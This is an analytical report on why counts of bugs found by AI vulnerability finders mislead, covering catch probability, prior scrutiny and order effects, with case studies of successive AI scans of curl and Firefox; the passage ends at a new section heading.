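# Measuring how good an AI bug finder is when some code has already been searched harder than other code

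## What does the number of bugs found measure?

AI bug finders are systems that use large language models to search software for mistakes, above all mistakes that an attacker could exploit. They read code, guess where it might go wrong, and often run the program to test the guess. Aas (2026), in an essay on software security, dates the point at which they became essential to the field to early 2026. A year earlier, by the same account, there was a good chance that most of the AI-written reports reaching an open-source project were worthless. By 13 November 2026 the number of vulnerabilities disclosed that year had passed 100,000, more than double the total for 2025, according to Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*

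An AI bug finder's reputation usually rests on how many bugs it has found. LWN's *Firefox*, for example, excerpts a post in which Mozilla credits a single AI model with finding 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. Lawfare describes finding unknown flaws in mature, widely used software as, at some level, "the one true unsaturated evaluation" left for language models, meaning the only test on which they still have room to improve. That makes sense, because a model cannot have memorised bugs that nobody had found. But nobody knows how many bugs the code contained, so a high count can come from a good finder or from code that nobody had searched carefully.

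### Terms

*Vulnerabilities* (2022), from the US government's vulnerability database (NVD), defines a vulnerability as a weakness in the logic of software or hardware that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability when someone exploits it. OpenSSF's *Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE)* describes a CVE as an entry in a public catalogue of such flaws, with one record for each vulnerability. The catalogue covers only publicly disclosed flaws, so a CVE count leaves out those that a project finds and fixes without disclosing them. "Bug" is a broader term that also includes mistakes with no security consequence. The arithmetic below works for both bugs and vulnerabilities.

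There are several ways to search code for bugs. In fuzzing, a program generates huge numbers of inputs, feeds them to the software and monitors it for crashes or other signs of trouble. Static analysis checks code without running it, typically against rules for known kinds of mistake. In a code audit, a person reads the source and reasons about it, which is slow but finds bugs that fuzzers miss. An AI agent does some of each. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe an agent in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* as "a model in a harness that gives it tools and keeps it working". The harness is ordinary software that passes files to the model, runs the model's commands and starts the next session.

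The harness can matter as much as the model. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to audit whole code repositories, and the agents found under 1% of the bugs that the maintainers went on to fix. Splitting each repository into small groups of files, and giving each group its own session, raised that share roughly tenfold. So it makes little sense to credit a find to the model alone. In this report, "finder" means the model, harness, prompts and budget together, and "target" means the body of code being searched, at one stated version.

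A raw count of reports can overstate the number of bugs found, because some reports are false positives, meaning the bug isn't there, and others describe the same bug. A confirmed finding is a report that the maintainers or a reproducible test have shown to be real, and a finder's yield is the number of distinct bugs on a target that it reports and that are confirmed. Kim and colleagues received 334 reports from seven models and accepted 248 as distinct bugs, treating two reports as one bug when a single minimal fix would repair both. They set aside 28 as duplicates and rejected 58. Most of the rejected reports were not shown to be wrong. In 24 cases nobody could reproduce the crash, in 21 the demonstration program failed to build, and in 12 a required file was missing. The raw number of reports was about a third higher than the yield.

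### One number from two unknowns

Suppose a target holds N undiscovered bugs. For a given finder at a given budget, each of them has a catch probability, which is the chance that the finder finds that bug. Write p₁ for the catch probability of the first bug, p₂ for the second, and so on. Then:

expected yield = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N = N × (average catch probability)

The identity holds even if the finds are not independent. If finding one bug makes its neighbour easier to spot, the yield will vary more from run to run, but its average will not change. The average catch probability is also the finder's expected recall, where recall is the share of the bugs present that it finds.

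Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, write the same sum for a fuzzer, whose budget is the number of inputs it tries. If a random input triggers a certain bug with probability q, then n inputs all miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so the catch probability is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. A bug that one input in a million triggers has a 63% chance of turning up in a million inputs and is almost certain to turn up in ten million. For a bug that one input in a billion triggers, the chances are 0.1% and 1%. An AI agent doesn't draw inputs at random, so its catch probabilities don't have such a simple formula, but they also depend on its budget.

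A poor finder that catches each bug with probability 0.05 will find 20 bugs on average in a target with 400. A finder ten times as good, with a catch probability of 0.5, will find 10 on average in a target with 20. Judged by the number of bugs found, the worse finder looks twice as good. If the targets were swapped, the good finder would find 200 on average and the poor one would find 1.

An observer sees only the product of the number of bugs and the chance of finding each one. A yield of 20 could come from 400 bugs with a 0.05 chance of finding each, 40 bugs with a 0.5 chance, or 20 bugs and a perfect finder, and the yield alone can't distinguish these cases. Nor does a yield of zero show that there were no bugs to find, even after a fuzzer has run for a year, as Böhme (2018) notes in *STADS*, a paper that applies the statistics of species counts to software testing. If a finder had a 0.05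 chance of finding each of 20 bugs, and each find was independent of the others, it would find none of them 36% of the time.

N is the size of the target times its residual defect density, the number of undiscovered bugs per thousand lines of code. Size is easy to measure, but density depends on how many bugs the programmers introduced and how many of them earlier searches removed. Those earlier searches (audits, fuzzing, bug bounties, AI scans) make up the target's prior scrutiny. Aas compares the web browsers Firefox and Chrome. The two probably introduced vulnerabilities at about the same rate, but Chrome had far more resources for finding and fixing them, so Firefox has probably contained more of them over the years. This is an informed guess rather than a measurement. If it is right, the same finder should do better on Firefox, and its maker could report quite different results depending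 on which browser it chose.

The experiment by Kim and colleagues shows how much the choice of target can change a result. They ran seven models on the same twelve compiled Windows components, giving each model 3 million output tokens per component. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol found 116 bugs and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 found 56. The whole difference comes from three components that parse the contents of disk images, where Sol found 99 bugs and Opus found 39. Across the other nine components, each model found a total of 17. Sol averaged 33 bugs per component in the disk parsers and just under two elsewhere, a seventeenfold difference on the same budget per component.

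Among the functions that at least one model had inspected, the models traced bugs to about 33 per thousand in the parsers and about 3 per thousand elsewhere. The parsers may hold ten times as many bugs, or their bugs may be easier to trigger (the models' experiments crashed the system several times as often there). The density of found bugs doesn't show which, because it is itself a yield and depends on both how many bugs the code holds and how easy they are to find.

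### Easy bugs go first

Bugs differ greatly in how hard they are to find. Böhme and Falk ran a fuzzer twenty times on each of 25 programs in a Google test suite, all with a known vulnerability. In the networking library c-ares, every run found the bug within twenty seconds. In two other programs, harfbuzz and lcms, no run found it in up to six hours. AI finders show a similar spread. The best model in *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026) found a bug in 60 of 77 challenges built from open-source code, but no model found one in 13 of the challenges, although each contained at least one verified vulnerability.

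The example pool used from here on is an invented target with 100 bugs. Fifty are easy, with a catch probability of 0.9, and fifty are hard, with a catch probability of 0.1. A finder searches the target, the maintainers fix everything the finder reports, and then an equally good finder searches for the bugs that remain.

| Search | Easy bugs present | Hard bugs present | Average catch probability | Expected yield |
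|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0.50 | 50 |
| 2 | 5 | 45 | 0.18 | 9 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 40.5 | 0.11 | 4.5 |

The first search removes half the bugs, but the second finds less than a fifth as many as the first. The 50 bugs found were mostly easy and the 50 left are mostly hard, so both N and the average catch probability fall. Aas writes that a program has some finite number X of vulnerabilities and that fixing one leaves X − 1. That is true, but the fixed bug is usually among the easiest to find, so fixing it removes more than its share of the future yield. Someone judging by counts would rate the second finder at less than a fifth of the first, even though the two are equally good.

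Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* expects the same across software in general, with AI presumably clearing out the obvious flaws first and leaving the subtle ones. Böhme and Falk quantify the effort needed to find the subtle ones, at least for fuzzing. Finding the same bugs in half the time takes twice as many machines, but each additional bug found within a fixed time may require doubling the machines again.

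The table assumes that a bug's chance of being found doesn't depend on how many searches have already missed it. But real finders have blind spots, and a finder that misses a bug because of one will probably miss it again. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) studied bug bounty programs, which pay outside researchers for reports, and found that a researcher who stays with one bounty program becomes much less likely to find new bugs in it. The paper gives this as a reason to bring in new people, and recommends that programs encourage researchers to move between them. Whether a bug is "easy" or "hard" therefore depends on the finder as well as the bug. A new finder with different habits may do better than the table's second row, and the old one run again may do worse.

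The table also assumes that nobody adds bugs. In a live project, any change can introduce new ones, and Aas points out that this includes fixes. To keep both fixes and new bugs from affecting a comparison, every finder needs to search the same frozen snapshot of the code.

### Uplift over what?

People who want a better measure of a finder than a raw count often speak of its uplift. In AI evaluation, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the word most commonly means a change in human capability or performance from having access to AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses "volume uplift" for the number of attacks with AI divided by the number without. Here, uplift without a qualifier will have its natural meaning for bug finders, which is how much more a finder finds than a stated baseline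 finder on the same code with the same budget. In practice people use the word for at least three quantities, and a finder can score higher than another on one of them and lower on a different one.

One is skill on a fixed set of bugs. Every finder faces the same N, so a difference in finds has to come from catch probabilities. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) compares finders on 40 vulnerabilities from AIxCC, a US government contest for automated bug finding. The new system found 36, the contest's winner 29, and Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, 26. Skill on a fixed set is the quantity to look at when judging how dangerous a model is, because attackers choose their targets and have little reason to choose code that others have just cleaned. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's safety threshold, which depends on whether a model gives "material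 uplift" to a moderately skilled person trying to discover new, high-value vulnerabilities, beyond what other public tools provide. A model could meet that threshold and still find almost nothing in a heavily searched program. Recall on a fixed set isn't enough to show whether a model meets it, though, because the threshold compares a person who has the model with a person who has only the other tools, and somebody has to test both.

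Someone choosing a tool for one codebase with a limited budget needs to know how many bugs each finder will find in that code per dollar. Ranking finders by cost per bug can give a very different order from ranking them by number of bugs. In the Windows experiment, Sol found six times as many bugs as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 116 to 19, but DeepSeek's cost $11 each in model fees and Sol's cost $37. (The figure was $175 for Opus and $165 for xAI's Grok 4.7.) The $11 is an average, though, and DeepSeek found fewer bugs as its search went on. It found 10 in its first million tokens per component, 7 in the second and 2 in the third, while Sol still found 43 in its third million. If each model's fees were spread evenly over its tokens, the bugs found in the third million cost roughly $35 each for both models.

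The fees also don't include the buyer's time. Half of the 32 reports from another model, Kimi K3, failed validation, and in an ordinary company a person would have had to find that out by checking them. The buyer can also use more than one finder. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* describes a security team that compared several vendors with its own harness and found that the vendors and the harness each caught vulnerabilities the other had missed. AISLE sells a bug-finding tool and benefits from this conclusion, but we would expect the same result if finders tend to miss different kinds of bugs.

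For planning a defence, what matters is how many bugs the AI finds beyond those the existing process would have found in the same period. A project with fuzzers, auditors and a bounty program would have found some of the AI's bugs anyway. *Agentic Fuzzing* (2026) describes how its AI system reported a bug in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, a day after the V8 team's own fuzzers had found it. The developers were glad of the explanation that came with the report, but the report did not add to the number of bugs found. If the AI had reported the bug two weeks sooner, it would have been 13 days ahead of the fuzzers. The bug would then have counted as an extra find over the week that began with the report but not over the month, so the definition has to specify the period.

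Paina and colleagues estimate that cases like that one are the exception, at least for ordinary bugs in Python and JavaScript projects. At the maintainers' current pace, more than two thirds of the valid bugs that agents report would still be there in ten years. This figure is rough because it extrapolates a decade from eighteen months of fixes. A bug that maintainers would leave alone for ten years is certainly an extra find, but they may not have much wanted to fix it.

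The example pool shows how much this quantity can differ from skill. Suppose the existing process catches easy bugs with probability 0.9 and hard ones with probability 0.1, and that a new finder's hits and misses are independent of it. A new finder with those same probabilities finds 50 bugs, of which the existing process would have found 41, so it adds 9. A second finder catches only a tenth of the easy bugs but half of the hard ones, so it finds just 30 bugs but adds 23. The first finder is the better choice for a project whose code has never been searched, and the second is better for a project that already runs the existing process.

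## What happened when AI tools searched curl one after another?

curl is an open-source program and library (libcurl) for transferring data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg, its founder and lead developer, counts more than twenty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and servers. It has 176,000 lines of C code. The maintainers have fuzzed the code for years and constantly run static analysers on it, and outsiders have audited it several times. Since 2025, AI tools have also searched it one after another. The maintainers publish their verdicts on many of the reports and list the releases that each vulnerability affects, so it is possible to count what an old scan missed.

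### The scan of May 2026

The first large batch of AI reports came from two tools, ZeroPath and AISLE. By 17 October 2025 the maintainers had worked through all 809 potential issues and fixed about 15% of them, or roughly 120, according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*. Stenberg thought then that the project had "mostly done all the easy fixes" and that returns were diminishing. More fixes followed, and in May 2026 he estimated that AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security had prompted 200 to 300 in total over the previous eight to ten months, including the 2025 batch. Probably a dozen or more of those bugs had become CVEs.

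In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered so good at finding security flaws that it gave access only to selected organisations at first. It also offered access to open-source projects through the Linux Foundation. Stenberg signed up but never got to use the model. Instead, someone with access scanned curl and sent him a report, which arrived on 6 May.

The scan covered 178,000 lines, and the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After some hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were false positives because curl's documentation already described the behaviour. The report also described about twenty bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, almost none of which were false alarms.

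Stenberg concluded that the hype around Mythos was "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that this setup found more flaws, or more advanced ones, than earlier tools had. He allowed that the model might be a little better than the others, and that curl was only one codebase. He rated AI tools in general well above traditional analysers.

SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* collected some of the replies. Some argued that Mythos found little because curl had already been heavily audited, not because the model was weak, and pointed to the roughly 270 vulnerabilities it had helped Mozilla find in Firefox. Others sided with Stenberg. One commenter thought it highly improbable that Mythos had found the only vulnerability left in curl, and Erik Cabetas of Include Security had heard of similar results from several other organisations with access. Under Stenberg's post,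 a reader wondered whether the person running the scan had prompted the model just once. If so, the earlier tools might have found more because people had used them more.

### The order effect

Stenberg wrote that every earlier AI tool had led to more fixes than Mythos. He attributed this to the first tools having more bugs to find, and easier ones. This order effect also appears in the example pool, where an identical finder run twice, with fixes in between, finds 50 bugs the first time and about 9 the second.

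A better finder can still look worse if it goes second. Suppose it catches easy bugs with probability 0.95 and hard ones with probability 0.3, three times the first finder's chance on the hard ones. On untouched code, it would find 62 or 63 bugs. If it goes second, with 5 easy and 45 hard bugs left, it finds about 18, roughly a third as many as the first finder found. Even a perfect finder going second could only match the first finder's count, because only 50 bugs are left.

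So we can learn very little about Mythos from the ranking by volume. But the order effect may not explain the whole result. In the pool, the share of the remaining bugs that an unchanged finder catches falls with each pass, but it levels off at 10%. To judge whether one vulnerability was a respectable or a terrible share of what curl had left, we need to know how many vulnerabilities the code held on 6 May. Nobody knew that number in May, but the searches of the next six months established a minimum.

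### The next six months

curl 8.21.0, released on 24 June, fixed 18 vulnerabilities, the most for any release up to then, as Stenberg (2026) noted in *[Daniel's week] June 26, 2026*. AISLE had found six of them, including one that had been in curl since March 2001. AISLE (2026) credits Stenberg's May post with prompting a wave of research on curl. If so, the disappointing scan itself led people to search harder.

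The curl maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July because Stenberg and the others needed a rest. The next release, on 2 September, fixed only nine vulnerabilities, and the July pause must be part of the reason.

On 24 August Stenberg posted that only three CVEs were pending, that Mythos "says it can't find any more" and that Codex Security showed an empty list. AISLE then ran its own tool. The next day Stenberg posted that there were 29 reports from AISLE and none from Mythos. Six of AISLE's reports that week became CVEs, all low severity. AISLE said that all but one of the rest were real but minor bugs.

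Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, points out that the zero was public before AISLE started, so AISLE could not have picked a convenient baseline afterwards. That's a fair point, and it also helps that curl's maintainers judged the findings. But Fort's "six to zero" compares a tool on a fresh pass with tools whose earlier finds the project had already fixed. AISLE had searched curl before too, but the company says it made important improvements to its product in late summer, so it was in effect a new tool. The result is also subject to selection, because AISLE would be unlikely to publish a post about finding nothing.

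Three weeks later, on 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported one of the worst curl vulnerabilities in a long time. She had found it with OSS Scanner, Anthropic's new scanning service for open-source projects. The bug was a use-after-free in curl's HTTP/2 code, meaning that the program goes on using memory it has already released. Stenberg explains that, under a long list of conditions, a malicious server could use it to run its own code on the victim's machine. curl had published only two other high-severity vulnerabilities since 2021, according to Stenberg (2026) in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*.

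The project brought its next release forward to 14 October and published 24 CVEs that day. AISLE had found 18 of them in an audit that Stenberg had requested. That brought AISLE's total for the year to 35, which Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, describes as more than any other group or individual has ever found in curl. Two days after the release, the maintainers had five more confirmed vulnerabilities to deal with, and Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 16, 2026*, wrote that the wave of reports was clearly "not over".

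The maintainers then enrolled curl in OSS Scanner. On 5 November the service sent them a single email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities, along with 23 ordinary bugs that they have yet to analyse. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the initial verdicts on the 45:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

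The completely wrong one had the problem backwards, and its proposed patch would have created the vulnerability it described. Stenberg doesn't say how many of the 45 the project already knew about. The 11% he confirmed is hard to compare with earlier figures because curl had recently adopted a stricter standard for calling something a vulnerability.

The share that pointed to a real problem is more informative. It was 41 of the 45, compared with about 15% of the 2025 batch. The order effect can't explain this rise, because as real bugs get scarcer, a tool that raises false alarms at a steady rate should be right less often. So the tools, or the people who filter their output, seem to have become much better at discarding false alarms. The two batches came from different tools, and the maintainers may not have judged them by quite the same standard, but the gap is very large. A strict filter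 can also discard real bugs, so this alone doesn't show that the newer tools find a larger share of the bugs in the code.

### How many of these bugs were there in May?

A vulnerability reported in October may have been in the code for twenty years or for two months. curl's records show which, because they list every release that each vulnerability affects. The release closest to the May scan is 8.20.0, dated 29 April. The scan used a slightly later version from the project's repository, but the two were nearly the same code because the period for adding new features had not yet opened (Stenberg, 2026). Any vulnerability that affects 8.20.0 and that curl published later was almost certainly in the scanned code.

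In mid-November, curl's vulnerability table showed 46 vulnerabilities from June, September and October that affect version 8.20.0, going by the version ranges in curl's CVEs. They include all 18 from June, all nine from September and 19 of the 24 from October. The other five from October entered the code after the scan.

| Date of release | CVEs published | Already in 8.20.0 | Running total | Upper limit on the May scan's recall |
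|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 June | 18 | 18 | 18 | 5.6% |
| 2 September | 9 | 9 | 27 | 3.7% |
| 14 October | 24 | 19 | 46 | 2.2% |

The scan's one confirmed vulnerability is among the 46, so its recall on vulnerabilities was at most 1 in 46, or about 2%. This is an upper limit because the code surely held others that nobody has found yet. The vulnerabilities that the maintainers have confirmed since the October release will lower it slightly if they were already in the code when it was scanned.

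The 2% recall comes from a single run, so it partly reflects luck. If a finder's average catch probability were 0.1 and its hits were independent, it would find at most one of 46 bugs about 5% of the time. Bad luck could therefore explain some of the shortfall, but probably not most of it. The figure also depends on what the curl project classifies as a vulnerability, so it excludes the twenty or so ordinary bugs in the report.

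The limit depends even more on how hard people have searched since. It would still be 5.6% if everyone had stopped looking at curl after the June release, but if they had stopped on 6 May, it would be 100% and the scan would look perfect. This kind of check can show that a scan missed a lot, but it can't show that a scan missed little unless somebody searched thoroughly afterwards. For the same reason, comparing the limit for a scan of curl with the limit for a scan of a project nobody has searched since would be a mistake.

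Two finders that searched the same code are easier to compare, because the unknown number of bugs cancels out of the ratio of their recalls. AISLE had found six of the 46 by the June release, so its recall up to then was at most 13%, and six times that of the Mythos scan whatever the true total is. This ratio doesn't adjust for effort. Several AISLE engineers spent a lot of time on curl over the year, while Stenberg never learned how many tokens the Mythos scan used. Because the two efforts were so different in kind, the ratio doesn't measure how much better one tool is than the other at equal budgets.

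Under the order effect, an unchanged finder should find less on each pass, but AISLE's CVEs went from five in autumn 2025 to six in June, six in September and 18 in October. Newly introduced bugs can't be the main reason, since at least 13 of October's 18 were already in 8.20.0. AISLE's tool must have improved, or its people must have put in more work, and the counts don't separate the two.

Earlier finds can also help later searchers find more bugs. Stenberg has noticed that whenever curl announces a set of CVEs, many researchers feed the fixes to their models and look for similar mistakes nearby. The example pool leaves out this effect.

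The same check works for 24 August, when Mythos and Codex Security had nothing more to report. Release 8.21.0 has 33 known vulnerabilities, all nine from September and all 24 from October, and 21 of the October ones are still in 8.22.0. Those 21 were in the code both in June and on 2 September, so they were also there on 24 August. Adding the six that AISLE reported that week gives at least 27 vulnerabilities that were in the code that day and that curl had not yet confirmed, including the high-severity HTTP/2 bug. AISLE's August run did better than the other two tools, but it found at most 6 of the 27, or 22%, and those six did not include the HTTP/2 bug.

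### Clean code, a weak model or a shallow scan?

curl was far from clean in May. The code that Mythos searched held at least 45 other vulnerabilities, or at least one for every 4,000 lines or so. The people who credited curl's robustness were right in a weaker sense, because most of these bugs were minor. Of the 27 that curl published in June and September, the maintainers rated 22 low severity and five medium. Stenberg complains that many recent AI finds depend on odd sequences of options that people are unlikely to use. A team that cares only about serious flaws could reasonably say that the code was in good shape, at least until the HTTP/2 bug turned up.

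The evidence about the model is mixed. Mythos found nothing in August, when the code still had at least 27 vulnerabilities, which makes it harder to blame its meagre result in May on one unlucky or careless run. Then OSS Scanner, from the same company, found the HTTP/2 bug and 41 real problems in the November batch. If OSS Scanner runs on Mythos, the model was capable of finding such bugs and something else limited it in May. If it runs on a newer model, its results aren't evidence about Mythos. Stenberg doesn't think Anthropic has officially said which model the service uses.

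Stenberg quoted parts of the scan's report in May and published the rest in July. The report has a remark near the top that curl is one of the most fuzzed and audited C codebases in existence, and that finding anything in its most heavily used parts is unlikely. An agent that starts from that assumption may well give up early, although nobody has tested whether this one did. According to the report's note on method, several instances of the model read files in parallel, and the main session then checked each suspected bug against the source. The note has no mention of running the program to provoke a crash.

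The report also lists the parts of curl that the scan covered, including all three versions of HTTP, every authentication mechanism and connection reuse. Several of the later CVEs are in these parts, so the scan missed bugs in code it had covered. The June release alone fixed three bugs in which curl wrongly reused a connection, a flaw in an authentication routine that freed the same memory twice, and a use-after-free in the HTTP/2 code. The scan found no memory-safety vulnerabilities (errors in how a program handles memory, such as the last two), but release 8.20.0 had at least seven that curl has since published.

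This fits either a shallow scan or a weak model, since both would give a low catch probability. A bigger budget, better prompts or a better harness would have raised that probability if the scan was shallow but not if the model was weak, and we can't tell which from one scan. A shallow scan seems the more likely explanation for a good part of the shortfall. Paina and colleagues got a tenfold gain just by dividing up the code differently, which shows how much a poor setup can hurt a model's results. The best reason to doubt the shallow-scan explanation is that Mythos found nothing in August.

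The main parties to the argument have something to gain from its outcome. AISLE argues in its posts about curl that a well-built system, like the one it sells, can beat a more powerful model. In November, AISLE announced that Cohere, which develops language models, had bought it. Anthropic sells access to its models and benefits when they find dramatic bugs. Stenberg sells neither product, but he didn't run the May scan or choose its prompts, and he based his verdict on someone else's report. The counts of confirmed vulnerabilities are more trustworthy than the commentary because curl's maintainers decided each case, regardless of who reported it.

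One of Stenberg's readers suggested running Mythos on an older version of curl, from before the other AI tools had led to so many fixes. This would have been a better test, because Mythos would have had the same bugs to find as the earlier tools, removing the order effect. Stenberg replied that he would leave such comparisons to someone else, because he mostly cared about improving curl.

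## Why do results from single projects mislead?

Firefox is probably the best-documented success of an AI bug finder. In February 2026 Anthropic searched the browser with its model Claude Opus 4.6 and sent 112 reports to Mozilla, Firefox's developer, over two weeks. Mozilla fixed more than 100 bugs as a result, 22 of them security flaws (Axios, *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI*, 2026). In April it released Firefox 150 with fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla called this an "initial evaluation" in its announcement, quoted in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026). Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs across all its April releases, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

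Almost everything else about the search changed along with the model, so the increase from 22 vulnerabilities to 271, about twelvefold, doesn't show that Mythos is twelve times as good at finding them as Opus 4.6.

### What changed besides the model

After fixing the February bugs, Mozilla's engineers built their own harness on top of their fuzzing system, according to *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. In this harness, the model writes and runs a test case for each suspected bug, which filters out speculative reports. The engineers first asked Opus 4.6 to find sandbox escapes, bugs that let an attacker who already controls the process displaying a web page break into the rest of the browser. They watched the early sessions and adjusted the prompts, then ran many sessions in parallel on temporary virtual machines, with each session searching one file. The search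 also widened, and the sample of reports Mozilla later published ranges from HTML tables to DNS lookups. More than 100 people contributed code, while others triaged reports, tested fixes and managed releases.

The new harness alone could account for much of the increase. Mozilla gave each machine one file, which is close to the change that produced the tenfold gain for Paina and colleagues. If it also produced a tenfold gain in Firefox, the better model would account for only a factor of 1.2. This is only an illustration, because Paina and colleagues studied ordinary bugs in other languages, and Anthropic may already have divided up the code in February.

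It would help a great deal to know how many bugs Opus 4.6 found in the new harness. Mozilla says only that it was "an impressive amount". Its breakdown of the April fixes gives a hint:

| Who or what found the bug | Security bugs fixed in April |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (fixed in Firefox 150) | 271 |
| Mythos Preview (fixed in other releases) | about 37 |
| Other models in the same pipeline | about 37 |
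| Fuzzing and other internal methods | about 37 |
| Outside reporters | 41 |

Mythos found about eight times as many of these bugs as the other models. But Mozilla doesn't say how long it ran each model, and it may have fixed many of Opus's finds in February and March, when the monthly totals were already 60 to 70. Some of the improvement surely came from the model, since Mozilla's engineers used both models in the same pipeline and judged that upgrading the model improved the whole pipeline. Mythos also ran second, after Mozilla had fixed many of Opus's finds, so the order effect described for curl worked against Mythos.

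The last two rows of the table add up to 78, more than three times the 2025 monthly average of 21.5 given in Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month*. So April would have been exceptional even without the AI pipeline. Mozilla reports a significant rise in outside reports, and some of the people who sent them were probably using AI themselves.

### Has the rate fallen since April?

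Mozilla doesn't seem to have published a monthly total since April, so the best substitute is the number of security bugs fixed in each release. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026042145* (2026) counts 41 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, one for each CVE. Three of those CVEs were "rollups", entries that each cover many bugs. Together they covered 316, so the release fixed about 354 security bugs. By October Mozilla had stopped using rollups and was issuing an advisory for every bug, according to a note in *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026). Firefox 159 then had 167 security patches (Arghire, *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*, 2026), and Firefox 160 had 99 (窓の杜, *Mozilla、「Firefox 160」を正式リリース*, 2026). Mozilla also sped up its releases in September, so the later ones each cover two weeks instead of four.

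| Release | Date | Security bugs fixed | Weeks covered | Bugs per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 150 | 21 April | about 354 | 4 | 89 |
| Firefox 159 | 27 October | 167 | 2 | 84 |
| Firefox 160 | 10 November | 99 | 2 | 50 |

In late October Mozilla was fixing security bugs nearly as fast as in April. The rate fell to 50 a week in the next release, but that is still about ten times the 2025 average, and two releases are too few to establish a trend. There is also no sign that only minor bugs are left. According to Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026), Mozilla rated 108 of the 167 bugs in Firefox 159 (65%) as high severity. The share was 66% for the 271 bugs that Mythos found.

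These are rates of fixing, though, so they depend on the number of available engineers as well as the number of bugs found. Firefox's team now spends 27% of its engineering effort on security fixes, up from about 10% a year ago, according to *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026). A team with a backlog can keep fixing bugs at a steady rate for months after bug finding slows.

### The choice of target

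An AI bug finder's results depend heavily on which project it searches. Mythos found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox and only one in curl, partly because Firefox is a far larger program.

Anyone who wants to make a bug finder look good can choose code that few people have searched. In a live demonstration, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had Claude look for flaws in Ghost, a popular publishing platform. Within 90 minutes it found an SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker slip commands into a database query. The newsletter Resilient Cyber points out that Ghost had never had a critical vulnerability, which makes the find sound more impressive. But that record could mean either that the code was very good or that nobody had searched it very hard, in which case the demonstration was easier than it looked.

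A bug finder looks more skilled than it is on neglected code and less skilled than it is on heavily searched code. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber has the second problem. It found 81 previously undisclosed vulnerabilities in Firefox, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). That is less than a third of Mythos's count, but the finds reportedly date from the period since April, when Mozilla was removing hundreds of other bugs. The two counts therefore don't show whether GPT-6 Cyber is better or worse than Mythos.

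### Which results get published

Companies tend to announce their bug finders' best results. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving selected organisations access to Mythos, had about 50 partners when Anthropic reported in May 2026 on its first month. Resilient Cyber's summary of that update gives individual figures for only three: Cloudflare (2,000 bugs), Mozilla (271 bugs) and the security company Palo Alto Networks (over five times as many patches as usual). Microsoft said only that its patch volumes would keep growing.

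Suppose that 50 teams run the same finder on equally buggy projects and find 10 bugs each on average. If their counts vary only by chance, as counts of independent rare events do, the luckiest team will typically find about 18. Someone who hears only from that team will think the finder is nearly twice as good as it is. Real projects also differ in how many bugs they contain, so the best result will usually be even further from the average.

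Selective publication nearly always raises the estimate of skill. curl's disappointing scan became public because Stenberg writes about nearly everything that happens to curl, and most companies don't do that. Reporting every target, including those where the finder found nothing, would fix the problem. Glasswing's pooled total does this in part. The partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, or about 200 each on average. Cloudflare's 400 is twice that average and Mozilla's 180 is slightly below it, so neither was an extreme outlier. But the same average could also come from a few very large companies with thousands of finds and many partners with hardly any.

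### Budget and number of attempts

Mozilla got access to the models for free, according to 何. Its account of the Mythos search omits how many tokens the search used and how often the harness went over each file, both of which affect the yield. In the example pool, a finder with a 0.1 chance of catching each hard bug finds five of the 50 in one run. If it runs ten times on the same snapshot, and the runs are independent, its chance of catching each hard bug at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. It then also finds almost all the easy bugs, for a total of about 83, compared with 50 for a single run. A reader who assumed it had run once would greatly overestimate its skill.

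An undisclosed large budget therefore raises the estimate of skill, while a half-hearted attempt lowers it, as may have happened in the curl scan.

Davi Ottenheimer, president of the security consultancy flyingpenguin, criticised Mozilla for failing to show what Mythos could find that cheaper models or existing tools could not. He ran two of Anthropic's cheaper models, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, in his own harness. According to Security Boulevard, they found eight vulnerabilities in two minutes for 75 cents, and two of the eight matched bugs that Mythos had found. His criticism is fair, but his test doesn't supply the missing comparison. Two matches are few next to Mythos's 271 findings, and he ran the test after the Mythos results had come out, when it is easier to know which parts of the code are worth searching. Comparing the models would require giving each the same harness, files and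 budget, then counting the confirmed findings.

### What counts as one bug

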